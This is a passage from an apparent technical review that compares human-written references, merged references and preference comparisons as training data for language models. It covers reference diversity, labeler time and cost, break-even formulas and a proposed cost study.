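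A method that scores outputs can make better use of several references, as BLEU did in the BLEUBERI comparison with users' choices. SFT trains the model on each reference in turn, even when the model has already written something equivalent to another reference.

The study's image-captioning half tests merging more fairly, because annotators judged accuracy and naturalness instead of coverage. People wrote five captions for each image, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct merged them without seeing the image. Five annotators then ranked the trained and untrained models' captions for 50 images. The model trained on merged captions had an average rank of 1.87, compared with 2.64 for the model trained on all five captions separately, 2.68 for the one trained on a single caption and 2.82 for the untrained model. Training on five separate captions was again no real improvement on training on one. Merged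 captions are twice as long as individual ones, so some of their advantage may come from detail, but the untrained model wrote by far the longest captions and ranked last.

### When one reference is enough

One useful measurement is how much independent references for the same prompt differ. Chitale and colleagues turn each reference into a vector with an embedding model, compute the cosine similarity of every pair and divide the resulting matrix by the number of references. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of this matrix, its entropy is

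$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

They divide $S$ by the entropy of the same number of references drawn at random from the whole task. A result near 0 means the references have almost the same content, and a result near 1 means they vary about as much as answers to unrelated prompts. For example, if two references have a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and $S$ is 0.72. If two random references have a similarity of 0.4, their entropy is 0.88, and the result is 0.72 / 0.88, or 0.82.

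The average was 0.15 for translation, 0.61 for peer review, 0.62 for image captions, 0.90 for stories and 0.92 for dialogue. On this measure, one reference represents the alternatives far better in translation than in peer review. But the measure doesn't test quality. Translation has the lowest entropy of the six tasks Chitale and colleagues measured, yet Xu and colleagues' judge models often scored machine translations above the reference. An embedding may also miss a small but important difference, such as "less dense" versus "more dense".

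A more direct test would have several qualified people answer each prompt independently. Developers would train the model on one person's answers and measure the probability the model assigns to the others' answers before and after training. If that probability rises, the model is learning what good answers have in common. If it falls while the probability of the training answers rises, the model is learning one person's version at the expense of the others.

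Developers would also need to compare ways of using the same number of references. One model could train on four references for each of 1,000 prompts, another on one reference for each of 4,000 prompts, and a third on merged references for the first 1,000 prompts. Expert judges would compare outputs of similar length for overall quality, without knowing which model wrote them. If the second model did at least as well as the other two, one reference per prompt would be enough for that task. The result would hold only for references of similar quality, so the judges should also compare the references with the starting model's answers.

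## What references and comparisons cost

The number of references a developer can afford depends mainly on who writes them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) report paying about a fifth of a cent for GPT-4o's solution to a school maths problem. The professionals who supplied the references for GDPval spent an average of seven hours on each. Comparisons vary widely too, from about a tenth of a cent for GPT-4o's verdict on a maths answer to more than an hour of a professional's time.

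### Where the time goes

The most detailed published times come from Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They hired people to summarise passages of novels and to compare model-written summaries. A labeler took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a reference took about 6.5 minutes, and a comparison took about 4 if the labeler made only one for that passage.

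Reading takes more than half the time of that comparison, so the labelers usually made three comparisons per passage. The calculated time was 2.3 minutes per comparison, but the actual time was 1.8. Reusing a passage didn't work as well for writing, because when Wu and colleagues asked labelers for several summaries of one passage, the summaries were too similar to be worth collecting.

Labelers needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and about an hour to write its summary, so having them compare summaries instead of writing one would save less than a tenth of the time.

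Comparing can also be slow because the judge has to check facts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. People took about 15 minutes to research and write an answer, and about 10 minutes to compare two answers with their sources.

A comparison also often takes more than one click. On the labelling page in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, labellers rate an output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contains violent content or gives harmful advice.

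Someone also has to check the labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements in video calls. A price per label doesn't include this work. References need checking too, which means a second person has to read the prompt.

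Computing is the smallest cost of SFT on small models. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, using a GPU that cost $1.75 an hour, which comes to about $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives a smaller figure, apparently because of a division error.) Reinforcement learning costs more because it also requires generating and scoring outputs. RefAlign lowers the cost of scoring by using a network of 400 to 750 million parameters, whereas a reward model often has 7 billion or more.

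### Published prices

Prices are harder to find than times. Raghavendra and colleagues note that the developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation, and most figures that researchers quote are estimates. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the 304 words a labeler reads in a typical comparison of Reddit summaries by Google Cloud's list price of $0.11 per 50 words. This estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price in yuan, worth a little under a dollar at the time, for three annotators per pair. The most recent figure is Lambert's, for 2026.

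| Item | Price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer written by a person | $0.50–1.00 | 2021 estimate cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison by a person | $0.67 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| Comparison by three people | ¥6.3 | *HRLAIF* |
| Preference label by a person, 2026 | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | Lambert |
| Comparison by a language model, 2023 | $0.06 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
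| Maths solution by GPT-4o, 2025 | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Preference label by GPT-4o, 2025 | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |

The prices in the first row look too low for careful work. Someone who writes a reference every 6.5 minutes finishes about nine an hour and would earn $4.60 to $9.20 an hour. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, the same reference would cost $3.25, a comparison on its own $2.00, and a comparison in a batch of three $0.90. A WebGPT answer would cost $7.50 and a WebGPT comparison $5.00.

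### RefAlign's claim and the break-even point

The abstract of RefAlign's first version, from April 2025, says that collecting a single reference potentially takes less time than constructing preference pairs when several candidates are available. The abstract of the October 2025 version omits this claim and says only that a similarity reward can avoid the need for preference pairs and a reward model when references are available.

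Zhao, Xu and colleagues support the claim by counting comparisons, without measuring how long people take to make them. $K$ outputs contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine outputs contain 36. Finding the best of the nine takes only eight comparisons, because each new output is compared only with the best so far. This count covers choosing a reference from existing outputs, not writing one. The eight comparisons also show that the winner is better than each of the other eight outputs, so they yield eight preference pairs as well as a reference.

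For a written reference, the answer depends on three times. Let $r$ be the time to read the prompt, $w$ the time to write an answer and $c$ the time to compare two outputs. If one person makes all $n$ comparisons after a single reading, the reading time cancels, and the reference is cheaper when

$$r + w < r + nc, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{w}{c}$$

If a different person labels each pair, everyone has to read the prompt, and the reference is cheaper when

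$$r + w < n(r + c), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{r+w}{r+c}$$

With the times from the book passages, the first threshold is 4/1.5, or about 2.7 comparisons, and the second is 6.5/4, or about 1.6.

Labelling every pair is also unnecessary. A labeler can build a ranking by inserting the outputs one at a time, comparing each new output with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 21 comparisons for nine outputs, and the finished ranking settles all 36 pairs. The table shows the minutes for one prompt, where a written reference would take 6.5:

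| Outputs | Pairs | Each pair labelled separately | Every pair, one reading | Ranking by insertion (at most) | Choosing the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 144.0 | 56.5 | 34.0 | 14.5 |

Writing a reference takes longer than comparing two outputs, but less time than comparing four or more. For three outputs, it depends on the procedure. Labelling the three pairs separately takes almost twice as long as writing a reference, while labelling them as a batch takes 5.4 minutes at the measured speed of 1.8 minutes per comparison, slightly less than writing. If three annotators were paid to label every pair, as in *HRLAIF*, a single pair labelled separately by each of them would take 12 minutes in total, so writing a reference would be faster even for two outputs.

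Ranking nine outputs takes five times as long as writing a reference, but it produces 36 pairs, at less than a minute each. The pairs aren't independent. Nine outputs have only $9!$ possible orders, so a ranking can contain at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 unrelated yes-or-no judgments could.

#### Prompts without labels

A larger difference appears after labelling, because a similarity reward needs a reference for every training prompt, while a reward model can also score outputs for prompts nobody has labelled.

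BLEUBERI trained on 5,000 prompts. At the book summarisers' speed, people would need about 540 hours to write that many references. RefAlign's safety experiment used 38,000 prompts, and writing references for them would take about 4,100 hours. The 65,000 or so comparisons behind Stiennon and colleagues' reward model would take about 1,950 hours at 1.8 minutes each. These estimates are rough because they apply one task's times to others, but they suggest that references take less time than comparisons when a few thousand prompts are enough, and more when training needs tens of thousands.

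A developer could also pay the same person to write the reference and make the comparisons. Reading a passage, writing a summary and making three comparisons takes one person 11 minutes, compared with a total of 13.5 minutes if one person writes and another compares. However, people who have just written an answer may favour outputs that resemble it.

### The same hours spent two ways

Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to have their labelers write a comparable set of references. Wu and colleagues ran this test a year later. The same trained labelers wrote summaries of book passages and compared outputs, and the researchers then trained 6B models on different mixes. The hours below assume 6.5 minutes per summary and 1.8 per comparison:

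| Training data | Labeler hours | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,083 | – |
| 5,000 written summaries, 5,000 comparisons | 692 | about equal to the row above |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,167 | – |
| 10,000 written summaries, 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | significantly better than the row above |

The models in the first and third rows were trained with SFT only, and the others with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on a reward model. Replacing half of the written summaries with comparisons cut the time by about a third, with the same quality at the smaller size and better quality at the larger one. Wu and colleagues point out that a comparison contains less than one bit of information, while a written summary may contain thousands. The comparisons still helped the model more, presumably because they concerned its own mistakes.

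This is better evidence for comparisons than the Reddit experiments provide, because paid, trained people wrote the references. But every mix began with at least 5,000 written summaries, and the experiment used references only for SFT, so it doesn't show whether a similarity reward could have improved the model more with the same summaries.

WebGPT also used more labeler time for comparisons than for written answers. At the reported speeds, its roughly 6,000 written answers took about 1,500 hours and its 21,500 comparisons about 3,600. Labelers preferred the best model's answers to those written by the people who supplied the references 56% of the time. That model generated 64 answers to each question and used a reward model trained on the comparisons to choose the best one, so it needs extra computation for every question.

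### Balancing the Budget

Raghavendra and colleagues study how a developer should divide a fixed budget between answers for SFT and pairs for DPO. They carried out over 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. Budgets went up to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget spent on SFT. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. People wrote the Reddit references, and GPT-4o wrote the maths solutions.

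They first priced an answer and a pair equally, so the budget was the number of examples. Below 1,000 examples, spending everything on SFT worked best. With larger budgets, the best share to spend on pairs grew, often to three quarters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters spent on SFT.

Skipping SFT hurt performance, especially in maths. With a budget of 10,000 examples, moving a tenth of it from pairs to SFT raised performance on analytical tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 15–20%. In one problem, the task is to find the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, when one pair costs $33 and the other twice as much. After DPO alone, Llama repeated the same line about "38 + 0" over and over. After SFT alone, on 1,000 solutions, it set out the steps properly but subtracted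 the $5 and answered 94. After both stages, it gave the correct answer, 104. DPO can only shift probability between kinds of answer that the model already writes, and the untrained model rarely worked step by step.

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of an answer relative to a preference label. They had paid about twice as much for an answer as for a label when using GPT-4o, and the human prices in the table above gave them a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1. At 2:1, with answers at $0.002 and labels at $0.001, $10 buys either 5,000 answers or 1,000 answers and 8,000 labels. They also simulated ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 1:1 and 1:5 on maths and instruction following. Under most of these ratios, it was worth buying some answers first and then mostly labels. Buying mainly answers made sense only for small budgets, or when an answer was much cheaper than a label.

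The human ratio is based on weak figures, since it combines a 2021 estimate for annotating an example with the list-price calculation from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. If answers cost three or four times as much as batched comparisons, as the book summarisers' times imply, the case for pairs is stronger. The price of a maths pair may also be underestimated, because GPT-4o's instructions for scoring the solutions include a reference answer that someone has to supply.

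The study is only partly informative about similarity rewards, because none of its runs scored new outputs against a reference. Some SFT is probably still needed first, since a similarity reward also can reinforce only what the model already writes. The three-to-one split doesn't apply, because a similarity reward would use references for both stages and need no comparison pairs.

That plan has a possible weakness. In early experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance dropped when the same prompts appeared in both SFT and DPO, so they kept the two sets of prompts separate. If a similarity reward has the same problem, developers would need separate references for each stage, which would raise the cost.

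### Cheap references and expensive experts

A GPT-4o solution costs $0.0023, several hundred times less than the low estimate for a human answer. Lambert adds that human labour stays roughly the same price while models get better and cheaper. Once a model can write an adequate reference, hardly anyone will pay a person to write it.

Paid human work has therefore moved towards tasks that models don't do well enough or that nobody trusts models to judge. GDPval's professionals and the physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics are examples, though both groups produced tests, not training data. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a reference that takes an expert seven hours to write costs $700, about as much as seven one-hour comparisons.

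Such prices favour methods that use an expert's answer more than once. A developer could pay for the answer and, like Gunjal and colleagues, have a model derive the rubric from it. People can also correct a model's drafts, as Shi and colleagues did for 23 of their references. This should be cheaper than writing from scratch if most drafts need little work, but Shi and colleagues don't report how long the editing took.

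#### What is lost without a human writer

For school maths, replacing human solutions with a model's seems to reduce performance only slightly. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on human solutions and on GPT-4o's, and found that the results differed only slightly and improved at a similar rate with more data. However, they had discarded every GPT-4o solution with a wrong final answer, a check that most open questions lack.

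Lambert describes synthetic preference data as low in noise and high in bias, and the same is probably true of synthetic references. When one language model writes all the references, its mistakes tend to repeat instead of averaging out, and buying more of its answers only reinforces those mistakes in the trained model. The references also can't contain knowledge that the model writing them lacks. This may not matter for training a weaker model, but it makes the references of little use for improving the strongest model on tasks where it still performs worse than experts.

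The price of automatic labels is also a poor guide to their quality. In *HRLAIF*, simple labelling with GPT-3.5 cost ¥0.32 for a prompt with nine responses, but only 56% of the maths labels were correct. A multi-stage procedure cost ¥0.35 and got 80% right.

### The missing cost study

Nobody appears to have tested references used as a similarity reward against human comparisons at equal cost. RefAlign and BLEUBERI didn't pay anyone to write references, and the experiment with book summaries tried only SFT.

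A direct study could draw two teams from the same pool of labelers and give each team 500 hours. At the speeds above, the first team would write about 4,600 references, and the second would write 2,300 and make about 8,300 comparisons. The researchers would train two models on the first team's references, one by SFT alone and the other by SFT followed by a similarity reward. They would train a third using SFT on the second team's references and a reward model trained on that team's comparisons. A fourth would learn from 4,600 references written by GPT-4o, which would cost about $11 in total if each cost as much as a maths solution. Other people would judge the four models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

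The researchers would have to log the hours spent training and checking the labelers as well as the minutes per label. They should also repeat the study with a task for experts, because writing takes 1.5 times as long as comparing for WebGPT and as much as seven times as long for GDPval, and which method is cheaper may well change within that range.
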